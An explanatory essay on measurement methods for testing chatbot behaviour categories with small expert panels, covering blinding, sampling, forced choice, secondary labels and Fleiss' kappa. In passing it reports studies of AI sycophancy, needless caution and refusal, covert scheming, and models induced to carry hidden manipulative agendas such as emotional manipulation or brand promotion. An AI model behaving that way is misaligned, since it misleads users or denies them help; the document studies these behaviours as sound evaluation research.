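# Testing behaviour categories for AI systems with small expert panels, and what Fleiss' kappa can show

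## What an expert panel can test about an AI system's behaviour

In research on AI systems, an expert panel is a small group of people with relevant training who read examples of what a system did and sort them into categories of behaviour. For example, when a user says something false, a chatbot might agree uncritically, hedge, correct the user or refuse to go on. Before counting how often each happens, researchers need some assurance that other people can tell the four apart. Panels usually have three to ten members because specialists' time is scarce. Studies tend to summarise how often the experts agreed in a single figure, commonly Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected from random labelling.

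Some researchers sort behaviour because they want to change it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides, which the company calls taxonomies, to good and bad replies when a user shows signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI uses these guides both to train its models and to evaluate them. It estimates that an update cut undesired replies by 65% to 80%, but the reliability of that estimate depends on how well the guides distinguish desired from undesired replies.

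Other studies sort behaviour to find out which kinds occur. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) read real ChatGPT conversations until they had settled on eight kinds of failure that users don't complain about, such as a wrong answer that the chatbot states with full confidence and the user accepts. They then used an AI model to apply these categories to 100,000 conversations.

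### Why researchers do not rely on their own labels

In the 1970s several teams believed they had taught apes to use language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to do the same with a chimpanzee called Nim. He recorded every session, and when he played the recordings back he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they credited to Nim. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) retell the story in *Lessons from a Chimp* because they see similar habits in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend a system to have. One of their examples is a study of models playing chess. Its definition of hacking the game included moves that were merely unexpected, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, so a plain blunder would also have counted as hacking.

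Researchers may be biased, and they may also understand a concept intuitively without ever writing a definition that others could apply. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tempting shortcut of skipping the definition, asking annotators to rely on their own implicit understanding, and using the resulting labels as a substitute for the concept. Two colleagues who invented a category together can take this shortcut without noticing, because they share unwritten rules for applying it.

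Some researchers label data using their own categories, often for practical reasons. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) sorts replies from companion apps such as Replika into categories that include validation, caring and probing, and two of its authors supplied the human labels. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) used three annotators, two of them authors, to decide whether 48 chatbot interactions were sycophantic, meaning roughly that the chatbot told the user what the user wanted to hear. The annotators did not discuss the items, and pairs of them agreed 86.1% of the time. Working separately kept them independent of one another, but the two authors were still not independent of the theory. The paper presents the result as preliminary evidence.

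### One reply, followed through a study

In an invented case, a user tells a chatbot that he is about to move all his savings into one company's shares because the price has gone up every year. The chatbot replies, "You've clearly done your homework, and plenty of people have done well this way. Markets can be unpredictable, of course, but it sounds like a solid plan."

This reply is an item, one piece of behaviour for the experts to judge. The researchers wrote it to show uncritical agreement, and they record this intended category in a key that the experts never see. The panel consists of five financial advisers. Each receives the user's message, the reply and definitions of the four categories (uncritical agreement, hedging, correction and refusal) and, working alone, picks the category that fits best.

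The test depends on the experts not seeing the key, but other information can reveal the expected answer just as well. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines how chatbots respond to users with suicidal thoughts who have turned down a suggestion to seek help. The person who coded the replies saw neither the chatbot's name nor the codes an AI judge had already assigned. A coder who knows that a reply came from a chatbot with a bad reputation may well judge it more harshly.

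Once the labels are in, the researchers can compare them with one another and with the key. The two comparisons can come apart completely.

| What the five experts choose | Pairs of experts who agree | Labels that match the key |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement, all five | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Hedging, all five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Uncritical agreement three times, hedging twice | 4 of 10 | 3 of 5 |

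If all five advisers answer "hedging" because of the remark about unpredictable markets, they agree perfectly but all miss the intended category. Their labels have high reliability, which is the degree to which different raters, or the same rater on two occasions, give the same labels. If a study reported only agreement, this outcome would look the same as a complete success.

When experts disagree with the answer key, they aren't necessarily wrong. The key records what the researchers meant to write, but they may have written something else, or defined hedging so loosely that one token caveat qualifies. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that abstract concepts have no directly observable labels that everyone accepts, which is a large part of why measurements of them are so hard to check. A match with the key therefore shows that the experts read the item as its writers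 intended, which is less than "accuracy" implies.

A panel study raises three separate questions: whether the experts agree with one another, whether they recover the intended category, and whether the category captures the behaviour the researchers care about. The third question concerns validity, and it remains open even if the panel scores perfectly on the first two.

### Agreement that chance would produce

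The share of rater pairs that agree overstates a panel's consistency, because some pairs agree by chance. Two people who toss coins to choose between "desirable" and "undesirable" will agree half the time. If they choose at random among four equally used categories, they will agree a quarter of the time. Chance agreement can be even higher when a label is rare. If two people each attach a label to one reply in twenty at random, they will agree on about 90% of replies, nearly always because both left the label off.

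Something close to this happened in a study by Potts and Sudhof, which used two AI models as annotators. One of the features they labelled was implicit refusal, where the chatbot avoids a request without saying so. The two models agreed 92% of the time, yet kappa was 0.16. (Kappa is zero when raters agree only as often as chance predicts, and one when they always agree.) Potts and Sudhof treat such features as an intermediate step towards broader categories, on which the models agreed much better, so the low kappa has a limited effect on their main results. But the 92% figure would be of almost no use to anyone studying implicit refusals in particular.

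Correcting for chance agreement also changes how studies compare. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 50 clinicians sorted short case descriptions into four triage levels, with five to eight clinicians on each case. Pairs of clinicians agreed 63.1% of the time, and kappa was 0.502. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 26% agreement. Kappa is the fraction of the distance from chance to perfect agreement that the clinicians covered, in this case roughly half.

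OpenAI's clinicians agreed more often than the triage panel, 71% to 77% of the time, but they only judged whether replies were desirable or undesirable. With two options, chance agreement cannot fall below 50%. If OpenAI's percentages count agreeing pairs, its clinicians covered at most 42% to 54% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, about the same as the triage panel or less. OpenAI describes the agreement as "fair".

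### A category that experts recognise can still be the wrong one

Suppose that every reply the researchers write for uncritical agreement opens with a compliment. The panel could then identify the category every time by looking for compliments. Agreement among the panel and with the key would be high, but the study would have tested only whether financial advisers can recognise praise. By that standard, a chatbot that says "good thinking" and then carefully explains why the plan is dangerous would count as sycophantic, while one that endorses the plan in a flat, businesslike tone would not.

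*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) counts supportive language as inappropriate agreement only if the reply endorses, or fails to challenge enough, a claim that did not deserve agreement. The study also has a label for the opposite fault, pushing back against a user who was right. Annotators cannot apply such a definition from the wording of a reply alone. They have to know whether the user's claim was sound, which is one reason to use experts.

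All the experts on a panel can still make the same mistake. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) give an example from education research in *Modernizing Ground Truth*. A team that reduces "student engagement" to raising hands will label classroom videos very consistently but overlook every student who is quietly absorbed. Adding raters who use the same definition would not help.

Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026), in *NepPlural*, had three native Nepali speakers and three language models label 300 YouTube comments by the outlook on emigration that each comment expressed. Fleiss' kappa was about 0.55 among the people and, when the models labelled comments one at a time, 0.72 among the models. But the instructions required the models to pick an outlook for every comment, and the native speakers judged that 116 of the 300 expressed none.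 The models had agreed on outlooks that the native speakers did not find in the comments, an error that a check on agreement alone would have missed. Most of the gap between the models and the native speakers closed once the models could answer "none", so the error came largely from the instructions.

It can be a warning sign when scores for two categories move together but should not. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), five people scored 73 chatbot responses separately for sycophancy and for refusal. The more sycophantic a rater found a response, the less refusal the same rater tended to see in it, with a correlation of 0.71. When an AI judge scored the same responses, the figure was 0.07. Perhaps the people were treating two intended concepts as one, or perhaps the distinction is an artefact of a scoring guide that only AI judges could apply. The paper raises the second possibility as an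 objection to its own findings, and adds that its human panel was not independent. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, this is a question of discriminant validity, the requirement that measurements of different concepts should differ. High agreement among the five raters could not have shown which explanation was right.

Wallach and colleagues distinguish debates about whether a definition captures the right concept from debates about whether the labelling procedure follows that definition. An ordinary blind-labelling study mostly tests the procedure. An expert who thinks the researchers have misunderstood sycophancy can't express that by choosing one of four labels, so the study won't record the opinion unless someone asks for it.

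### Test materials and natural outputs

The researchers wrote the invented reply about savings as test material, to express a category. Real studies use such material too. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had nine clinicians check the written replies that their models would later choose from. If a panel recovers the intended categories, the materials express them clearly enough for experts to recognise. That result does not show that any model produces such behaviour unprompted, or that experts would recognise it if one did.

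The second gap is that examples written for testing tend to be clearer than a chatbot's ordinary replies. People who write examples of hedging discard the muddled ones, but a chatbot in ordinary use may give a compliment, a partial correction and a caveat in one paragraph.

Research on facial expressions offers a rough analogy. Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020) report in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* that viewers typically identify the intended emotion in 60% to 80% of posed expressions, while agreement on spontaneous ones has ranged from 15% to 65%. They caution that the earlier studies behind these ranges used different methods. In their own comparison, 124 people judged video clips from all 14 databases, and posed expressions were again easier to identify. Viewers also rated the posed expressions as more intense, and they identified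 intense expressions more often. An example written to show uncritical agreement is probably like a posed expression, but the research on faces can't show how much agreement would drop for actual chatbot replies.

Some studies fall in between, because a model writes the text but on instruction. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), researchers prompted language models to play users with a set level of suicide risk, and clinicians rated the risk they saw in the conversation. In NepPlural, three models similarly wrote 108 answers in the voice of assigned personas, and the same native speakers labelled the answers without knowing the assignments. The labels matched all four assigned traits in only a third of the answers. Nyachhyon and colleagues take this as a limit on the models, but a mismatch in such a design could also mean that the readers missed a trait the model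 had expressed. Even a perfect match would show only what the model can write when told to.

Natural outputs have no answer key, because nobody wrote them to show a particular category. Researchers have to rely on agreement between raters and whatever other evidence of validity they can find. The study of chatbots and suicidal users used natural replies. Its blind coder and AI judge reached a Cohen's kappa (a version of kappa for two raters) of just 0.28 on whether a reply accepted the user's wish to talk only to the chatbot, and the researchers dropped that category from their analysis. Examples written to fit the categories might never have exposed this problem.

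Natural outputs do not automatically show how common a behaviour is, either. The 100 replies in that comparison came from a sample that deliberately included extra cases of rare behaviours, and *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* warns against inferring prevalence from it. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its tests on especially difficult conversations, whose error rates do not represent average use. The setting matters too. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model in a contrived scenario to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance may be entirely convincing but does not predict what the actor will do offstage. Five experts could all correctly label a model's output in such a scenario "threatening", but their agreement would not show how the model behaves elsewhere.

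## Choosing the items, the categories and the experts

The decisions researchers make before any expert sees an item determine much of what the panel's agreement can mean. According to the textbook chapter *Observational Measurement of Behavior* (2021), observers should decide before collecting data what kind of session they will watch, how they define the key behaviours and what type of number will express the result. A panel study involves more decisions, and the categories come first because they determine which items are suitable and who is qualified to judge them.

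### Definitions that a stranger could apply

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) compares two definitions for experts who judge the work of AI coding systems. "High quality" is a bad definition because it leaves the standard to each rater. Under a better definition, work passes only if it does everything requested, breaks no stated constraint and makes no factual claim that the record doesn't support, which gives two raters something to compare.

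In the invented study of financial advice, a hedging reply would be best defined as one that gives the user some reason for doubt but neither endorses nor rejects the plan. Defining it as "a reply that expresses uncertainty" would be too broad, since almost any chatbot reply contains a "might". A boundary case shows where the category stops. If a reply says "of course, nothing is certain" and then wishes the user luck with remortgaging the house, it counts as uncritical agreement, because it ends by endorsing the plan. A counterexample helps prevent raters from treating every expression of uncertainty as hedging. For instance, "nobody can predict the market, but don't do this" expresses uncertainty but is a correction. Jarmak recommends including cases on which experts at first disagreed. Any replies used as examples in the definitions have to be left out of the study.

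A written definition can still be unclear. Agarwal and colleagues asked an expert on hateful content to rate the clarity of three written definitions of "hate-based rhetoric", each with its categories spelled out. The expert gave all three one out of five, including one that the researchers had adapted from a published coding manual. This is one expert's opinion, but it suggests that researchers should show their definitions to an outsider before relying on them.

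Some replies will fall between categories however good the definitions are, so experts also need a rule for these cases. *CooperBench* (2026), which examines AI coding agents that work together, counts a failure as a breakdown in coordination only if the agents' conversation contains explicit evidence of one. If the only evidence is in the code, the failure is labelled a programming error. This rule makes labels more consistent but excludes any breakdown that left no evidence in the conversation. In *Guidelines for reporting research using systematic coding of observed human behaviour (SCOBe)*, Hillen, Hoeben and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to report their rule for items that fit several categories when coders can assign only one. "Choose the best fit" is too vague, because one expert may go by the longest part of the reply, another by its last sentence and a third by what the user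 is likely to do next.

A single category with an unclear boundary can account for most of a study's labelling problems. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled 536 failures by teams of AI agents. Of the four categories, repeated or stalled progress had the lowest kappa, 0.374, and accounted for 86 of the 123 category labels that the final annotation added. The researchers responded by writing an explicit rule for that category. A small trial on spare items might have exposed the problem before anyone labelled hundreds of cases.

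### What a forced choice hides

Suppose the chatbot responds to the man with the savings plan by asking, "How much of your money is this, and when will you need it?" The chatbot isn't agreeing, hedging, correcting or refusing. If the form offers only those four labels, each adviser has to choose one anyway, and hedging is probably the closest. If all five choose it, the study will record perfect agreement on a label that none of them thinks is right. The language models in NepPlural agreed in much the same way on outlooks that the native speakers could not find.

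Psychologists have long argued about whether making viewers pick an emotion from a short list creates artificial agreement about facial expressions. *The forced-choice paradigm and the perception of facial expressions of emotion* (2001) tested adding an option stating that none of the terms was correct. Viewers still agreed on the usual labels more often than chance predicts, but they no longer agreed on wrong labels, and they chose "none" for unfamiliar expressions.

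Even with the extra option, a list of categories can make agreement too easy. *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)* points out that a viewer can easily identify a cackling face as amused if the alternatives are anger, sadness and boredom. Lists also help people by supplying the concepts. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, participants agreed less when they named expressions in their own words than when they chose among a few options, even after a correction for guessing. So a panel shows very little if it only separates uncritical agreement from outright refusal. The categories should include similar ones that people confuse, such as hedging and a polite correction.

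Experts may also use "none of these" to avoid hard decisions. Asking them to explain the choice in a few words discourages this, and the explanations may reveal a missing category. It also helps to include some items that fit none of the categories. Otherwise, if the experts never choose "none of these", researchers cannot tell whether every item fit a category or the experts felt obliged to pick one.

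Forcing raters to choose a single category also hides which other categories they considered reasonable, which is the main argument for secondary labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice with asking raters to select every reasonable option, and concludes that the single choice captures less information when instructions leave room for more than one answer.

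### Natural replies and induced ones

Before collecting items, researchers have to decide how much behaviour one item contains. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) divided conversations with a support chatbot into stretches of six chatbot turns. With ten turns, the most common category appeared in every stretch, and with three, the rarest never appeared, so those categories couldn't have distinguished one stretch from another. The advisers' items are shorter, a single reply with the user's message above it, so they can't reveal a chatbot that gives way only after several rounds of pressure.

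Researchers can collect items from ordinary use or induce the behaviour they want. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) induced it in *Unknown Unknowns* to find out whether automated detectors could catch "hidden intentions", covert agendas in a model's replies that steer what users believe or do. Their ten categories include strategic vagueness, emotional manipulation and unsafe coding advice. They had three objections to natural replies: the replies have no known correct labels, researchers can't control how often each behaviour occurs, and no stable set of everyday prompts brings out all ten behaviours in different models.

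So they made two small open models misbehave on cue. One setup was absurdly cautious about pizza, for example, and another promoted Mercedes to anyone asking about cars. For each category they generated replies to 400 prompts, half with the behaviour and half without, and took the intended label from the setup. Then they checked a sample of 40 replies per category, again half and half. Three AI security researchers who could not see the intended labels read the category's definition and independently judged whether each reply showed the behaviour. Their verdicts served only as an audit, and the original labels stayed as they were. Some of the results:

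| Category | Fleiss' kappa | Replies on which the annotators' majority matched the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated consensus ("most people think...") | 0.97 | 40 of 40 |
| Emotional manipulation | 0.93 | 36 of 40 |
| Needless caution and refusal | 0.83 | 35 of 40 |
| Strategic vagueness | 0.59 | 40 of 40 |
| Unsafe coding advice | 0.47 | 35 of 40 |

On vagueness, the kappa implies that one of the three annotators disagreed with the other two on about 12 of the 40 replies, yet the majority matched the intended label every time. On needless caution, the annotators agreed well with one another, but their majority contradicted the intended label five times. Perhaps the setup sometimes failed, or perhaps the definition did not quite describe what the setup produced. Srivastav and colleagues give the perfect matches a margin of error of zero, which is an artefact of their formula. A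 setup that failed on 5% of replies would still produce a sample of 40 with no failures more than one time in ten.

The audit is decent evidence that the induced labels are mostly right. It is much weaker evidence on whether people can tell the ten categories apart, because the annotators judged only one named category at a time. A reply full of flattery might have counted as emotional manipulation in one batch and as biased personalisation in another, and the audit would not have revealed the overlap. Annotators may also have been able to guess some labels without reading the replies. The setups misbehaved only on certain topics, and two of the three annotators had co-written the paper, so one who remembered that pizza was a trigger could have guessed the label from the question alone.

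Srivastav and colleagues also deliberately made the induced behaviour overt to give detectors the best chance of finding it. To show that the behaviour also occurs without being induced, they gave three publicly available models five prompts per category, and every model produced at least one example. They make no claim about how often it happens. A small panel has good reason to use both induced replies, which have an answer key, and some natural ones, which show whether the experts can handle ordinary material. The results should stay separate, because a pooled figure would mostly reflect the proportion of each kind of reply.

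### Balanced, natural and enriched samples

If researchers sample replies at random, almost all of them may fall into one category. In *The Company You Keep* (2026), which examines how language models respond to users with "dark triad" traits such as narcissism, GPT-4o labelled 694 replies as corrective, 39 as ambivalent, 29 as reinforcing and 5 as refusals. A random sample of 40 would contain about 36 corrective replies and, three times out of four, no refusals. A panel cannot show that it recognises refusals if its sample contains none. The frequencies are also uncertain, because a second model, Claude, labelled 116 of the replies as ambivalent, three times as many as GPT-4o.

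Jarmak works through a similar case, in which 950 of every 1,000 outputs are routine passes, 30 are borderline and 20 are clear defects. A random sample of 100 will contain about two defects, so one mistake changes the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. Drawing 40 outputs from each group makes that rate less sensitive to a single mistake, but the overall figure then no longer describes ordinary use. If a panel correctly labelled 39 of the routine passes, 24 of the borderline cases and 36 of the defects, its average accuracy would be 82.5%. Weighted by how often each group occurs, the same results give 96%. The unweighted average is the better guide to whether the categories are distinguishable, while the weighted one estimates how often the experts' labels would be right in practice.

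The balance of items across categories also affects kappa, because it changes how much agreement is expected by chance. For a first test of whether experts can distinguish a set of categories, it is sensible to include roughly equal numbers of items from each. The researchers shouldn't tell the experts that the numbers are equal, or an expert who has already used "refusal" eight times will start looking for another category.

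When items come from natural use, researchers can enrich the sample with the behaviour they are studying. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied whether chatbots comfort distressed users, offer them another perspective or endorse their reading of events. Endorsement was the least common, so they used one AI judge's scores to select extra cases with high and low scores. Enrichment depends on the tool that finds the cases. If the AI judge missed some subtle form of endorsement, the experts would have seen few examples of it.

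### Which experts

Chi and colleagues also provide evidence that expertise matters. Two people from a university's professional counselling programme labelled 60 of the replies, and about three members of the public labelled each of those replies. The public's majority vote identified only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both counsellors had marked. Because the counsellors agreed on all 30, the missed instances are hard to dismiss as borderline.

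The experts also had trouble agreeing. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.80 for comfort, 0.69 for offering another perspective and 0.40 for endorsement, with a confidence interval for endorsement of 0.04 to 0.64. Training helped people notice endorsement but did not make them agree about it. In the hidden-intentions audit, the security researchers agreed least on unsafe code, the category that might have seemed closest to their speciality.

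The expertise a panel needs depends on what each category's definition requires a rater to know, so it helps to check the categories one at a time. A rater can recognise a refusal without training in finance, but needs that training to decide whether a chatbot should have corrected a claim about pension tax. Even a financial adviser may be no better at that decision than anyone else if they never handle pensions.

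Five advisers from the same firm will probably agree more than five from different parts of the profession, but their agreement will mean less. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement in text coding, Krippendorff recommends raters whose qualifications are common enough that others could replace them, and enough raters to cover the diversity of the people who will have to understand the results. Jarmak notes that five experts can share an interpretation that another qualified group would reject. In finance, advisers paid by commission may think a remark is harmless when flat-fee advisers would call it an endorsement. In mental health, a behaviour therapist and a psychoanalyst may disagree about whether a chatbot's silence on a false belief is tactful or negligent. A panel of five is too small to compare schools of thought, but it can include more than one.

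Authors and their friends also make weak raters. Krippendorff lists close acquaintances and people with an interest in the outcome among the choices that inflate agreement. Agarwal and colleagues made their two expert evaluators co-authors in return for about 15 hours' work each, but kept them out of producing the material they judged. Even so, the team treated their verdicts as a way to find strengths and weaknesses, not as definitive validation. Where authors have to do the labelling, an outsider can check part of it. In *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?*, two authors coded the animals' behaviour, and another coder who knew neither the research questions nor the predictions scored 15% of the trials, with very good agreement. Adding such a check would take little extra work in most AI studies.

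Experts who help to write the definitions should not sit on the panel either, because they share the authors' unwritten rules.

### Keeping the labels independent

In a fully crossed design, every expert labels every item. The alternative is to divide the items among the experts. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, nine raters formed eight pairs to assess 67 people for personality disorders. One pair saw 19 people and another saw two, and the analysis left out four pairs because they had seen so few. If one pair agrees less often than another, its members may be less careful or its patients may have been harder to diagnose. When everyone labels the same items, an unusual expert stands out against the other four. Fleiss' kappa does not require a crossed design, as Jarmak notes, and dividing the items makes sense with dozens of specialists who can each spare half an hour. There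 is little reason to do it with five experts and a few dozen short replies.

Blinding means withholding information that could influence a label. Experts should not know the key, the name of the model, the other experts' choices or the result the researchers hope for. Removing the model's name may not be enough. Agarwal and colleagues decided that full blinding was infeasible because the methods they were comparing had recognisable styles, so they randomised the order of presentation to limit the bias. Raters may also have prior knowledge that could influence their labels. The student coders in *Treatment Engagement as a Predictor of Therapy Outcome Following Cognitive Behaviour Therapy*, for example, had worked on the trial whose recordings they were coding. Researchers who cannot blind their raters should report what the raters knew.

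Each expert should see the items in a different random order. A mild caveat looks like hedging after three flattering replies but hardly stands out after three stern corrections. If all five advisers read the replies in the same order, these contrasts push their judgements in the same direction, which raises their measured agreement. Fatigue has a similar effect, because they would all be tired when they reached the same items.

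### Practice, discussion and repeated items

Experts who have never used the form will make mistakes that have nothing to do with the categories. A calibration session addresses this by letting them practise on items that are not in the study. In *Development of the Observation Schedule for Children with Autism–Anxiety, Behaviour and Parenting*, coders trained on recordings that were not in the reliability sample. The practice items should also differ in substance from the study items. Jarmak warns that when people split a data set row by row, paraphrases of the same item can end up in both parts. An adviser who has just discussed a reply about remortgaging will recognise a paraphrase of it in the study.

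Practice becomes a problem when raters use it to negotiate their own rules for difficult cases. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), two research assistants labelled educational dialogues and reached kappas between 0.70 and 0.78. They had first discussed difficult cases at length, especially how to tell a confused student from a frustrated one who just wants the answer. The kappas show that those two people learned to make the distinction in the same way, but not whether a third person working from the written definitions would agree with them.

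If the five advisers discuss whether one sentence of warning is enough for hedging and settle on two, they will then agree about every reply with a single caveat. But the rule isn't written down, so five other advisers with the same definitions would still disagree. This is why Krippendorff lists undocumented training, discussion of the instructions and settling doubts by consensus among the causes of deceptively high agreement. Adding the rule to the definitions before the study begins lets any later panel use it and removes most of the objection.

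Discussion during the study does more damage, because coders can adjust their interpretations to match one another, which the glossary to the guidelines by Hillen and colleagues calls consensual coder drift. Long projects may still need regular meetings to keep coders' interpretations from diverging, but a panel that finishes in a fortnight does not.

In some studies, annotators discuss every label until nobody objects. The three annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) did this when deciding which AI agent had caused a failure and at which step. This may well be the best way to produce labels for other people to use. But because the procedure requires agreement, unanimous labels are no evidence that the categories are clear.

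Repeating some items also tests whether each adviser is consistent. An adviser who calls a reply hedging one week and uncritical agreement the next cannot agree reliably with anyone. For *From Guidelines to Social Media*, researchers coded ten randomly chosen videos again within two weeks and got a kappa of 0.94 with their own earlier answers. If advisers split over a reply but each gives the same answer twice, they probably understand hedging differently. If they also contradict themselves, the reply or the definition is probably unclear to each of them. Only the first label should count towards kappa, because counting both would give repeated items double weight.

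### A specimen design for five experts

The invented study of financial advice could use 48 replies, about as many as busy people can label in two sittings. That may or may not be enough to estimate kappa precisely.

| Decision | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Question | Can financial advisers, using only written definitions, tell apart four kinds of chatbot reply to unsound plans and claims about money? |
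| Categories | Uncritical agreement, hedging, correction, refusal and "none of these". Two advisers who are not on the panel help to write the definitions, with a boundary case and a counterexample for each category and a rule for mixed replies. |
| Items | 48 replies, each below the user's message: eight induced replies for each of the four categories, four that fit none of them, and twelve drawn at random from ordinary chatbot use. |
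| Experts | Five advisers who do not know the researchers or one another: two who charge fees, two who earn commission and one from a debt charity. |
| Practice | Six other replies on different topics. Each adviser works alone and sends questions in writing. The researchers answer by amending the definitions for everyone. |
| Labelling | Every adviser labels all 48 replies in an individual random order, over two sessions a week apart. Eight replies from the first session return in the second. |
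| Blinding | A colleague who wrote none of the replies removes model names and telltale formatting, assembles the forms and keeps the key. |

Each adviser gives 56 labels, which takes a little under two hours at two minutes per label. The panel produces 280 labels, of which 240 count towards agreement. The 180 first labels on induced replies, including those written to fit no category, can also be checked against the key.

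Before the first session, the researchers save a dated copy of the definitions, the items and the key. They record that "none of these" counts as a fifth category when they calculate kappa, and that they will report the induced and natural replies separately. They decide whether to ask for secondary labels, and what to do if an adviser skips items or drops out. They also commit to a response if the results are poor. For instance, if fewer than half of the labels on the eight hedging replies are "hedging", they will rewrite the definition or merge the category with a neighbouring one, and test the new version on replies the panel has not seen.

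## Letting experts give a primary and a secondary label

Suppose the chatbot had answered the man with the savings plan like this: "Putting everything into one company is a bad idea, and I'd keep at least half of it in a savings account. Then again, nobody knows what the price will do, and you could come out ahead." The reply corrects him and then partly withdraws the correction. Two advisers may read it the same way, yet one may label it correction and the other hedging. A rule for mixed replies, such as going by the final sentence, tells them which label to choose, but they need a secondary label to record the other behaviour they noticed.

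Sometimes the overlap comes from the categories themselves. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) sorted sentences from commercial documents by the reason each gives a buyer to buy. One example describes software that automates data processing and frees staff for strategic analysis. That could count as efficiency, as a better working life for the staff, or as safer compliance, since automation reduces human error. Five AI models answered nine yes/no questions about each of 4,699 sentences, with three questions per category. Of the sentences in which at least one model found a reason to buy, 44.6% fell into two or more categories. When a "yes" required at least three models to agree, the figure was still 36.4%. The researchers used the models to stress-test the written criteria, not to stand in for experts, but the result suggests that a single label would often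 have left out another category that applied.

### One label, two labels or all that apply

Requiring a single label is the quickest format, and the answers can be used directly in the standard calculation of Fleiss' kappa. But a single label hides which other categories an expert found reasonable, so differences in habit can look like differences in judgement. If two experts both consider hedging and correction defensible, but one habitually picks the milder label and the other the stronger, their answers count as a disagreement.

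Collecting more forced choices would not solve this. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues prove that researchers generally can't work back from forced choices to the sets of options that raters found reasonable, even if raters make no careless mistakes. The exception is a form that has a separate answer for every such set. This is easy with a yes/no question, because researchers can add "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. With four categories, a form would need four single labels and six pairs, plus more answers if some replies fit three categories.

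Asking experts to tick every category that applies records all the categories they see in a reply but not which one fits best, so a passing caveat counts as much as the main point. Experts also differ in how freely they tick boxes, which matters a great deal in a panel of five.

If experts give a primary label and an optional secondary one, researchers can still compute an ordinary kappa from the primary labels and compare it with those from other studies. The secondary labels record a second category that experts would have had to leave out if they were forced to choose one. An expert who sees three categories in a reply still has to drop one, but that should be rare with short items.

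The advisers need a clear rule for when to add a secondary label. A workable rule would be to add one only if they could defend it to a colleague as the main label. Under this rule, an otherwise enthusiastic reply that contains the remark "markets can be unpredictable, of course" would not get a secondary label of hedging. The form should also require an answer and include "no other category fits" as an option, because a blank could mean either that the expert found no other suitable category or that they skipped the question to save time.

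### Splitting one vote between two labels

When experts can give two labels, they can partly agree. Rosenberg and Binkowski (2004), in *Augmenting the kappa statistic to determine interannotator reliability*, faced this problem with 380 emails from a student computing society. Annotators gave each message one or two of ten labels, such as question, answer, scheduling or social chat, and if they gave two, they marked one as primary. The project at first discarded the secondary labels. Rosenberg and Binkowski objected that this contradicted the instructions to annotators and treated a message labelled "question, then answer" by one person and "answer, then question" by another as a complete disagreement.

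Their method treats a double label as one vote split in two:

1. The researchers choose a weight p between 0.5 and 1. A label that stands alone gets a weight of 1. If there are two labels, the primary one gets p and the secondary one gets 1 − p.
2. For each annotator they draw up a table with a row for every message and a column for every label, and fill in the weights.
3. They multiply the two annotators' tables cell by cell, which gives an agreement matrix. The sum of its cells, divided by the number of messages, is the observed agreement.
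4. For chance agreement, they work out the average weight that each annotator gave to each label, multiply the two annotators' averages label by label, and add up the results.
5. From these two figures they calculate kappa in the usual way.

For example, if p = 0.6 and one adviser answers "correction, then hedging" while another answers only "hedging", their agreement on that reply is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, because hedging is the only label they share. At p = 1 secondary labels have no effect, and at p = 0.5 both labels count equally.

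For the emails, the average kappa was 0.299 with secondary labels ignored and 0.281 with equal weights. So the extra labels did nothing to rescue a poor result. Rosenberg and Binkowski learned more by following individual messages as p changed, which divided them into four classes:

| How agreement on a message changed with p | Messages | Rosenberg and Binkowski's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 92 | Annotators consistently give one label; a clear example |
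| Low throughout | 183 | Annotators disagree with or without secondary labels; revise the manual or the labels |
| Higher with secondary labels ignored | 58 | Annotators agree on the primary label but use the secondary one inconsistently |
| Higher with equal weights | 47 | Annotators choose the same two labels in opposite order |

Only the 47 messages in the last row, about 12%, were the kind for which a secondary label is most useful. Many of them plainly contained both a question and an answer. Annotators disagreed on nearly half of all the messages however the researchers scored them. A panel study can use the same breakdown. If most of the advisers' disagreements about hedging and correction are reversals, the definitions may be fine and the advisers may only need a rule about which label comes first.

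### Why identical answers can score 0.52

The arithmetic is flawed because it scores identical two-label answers as only partial agreement. If two advisers both answer "hedging, then correction" and p is 0.6, their agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. If one of them had left out the secondary label, their agreement would have been higher, at 0.60. In a study with four equally common categories, two advisers who used two labels for every reply and matched each time would have a kappa of only 0.36.

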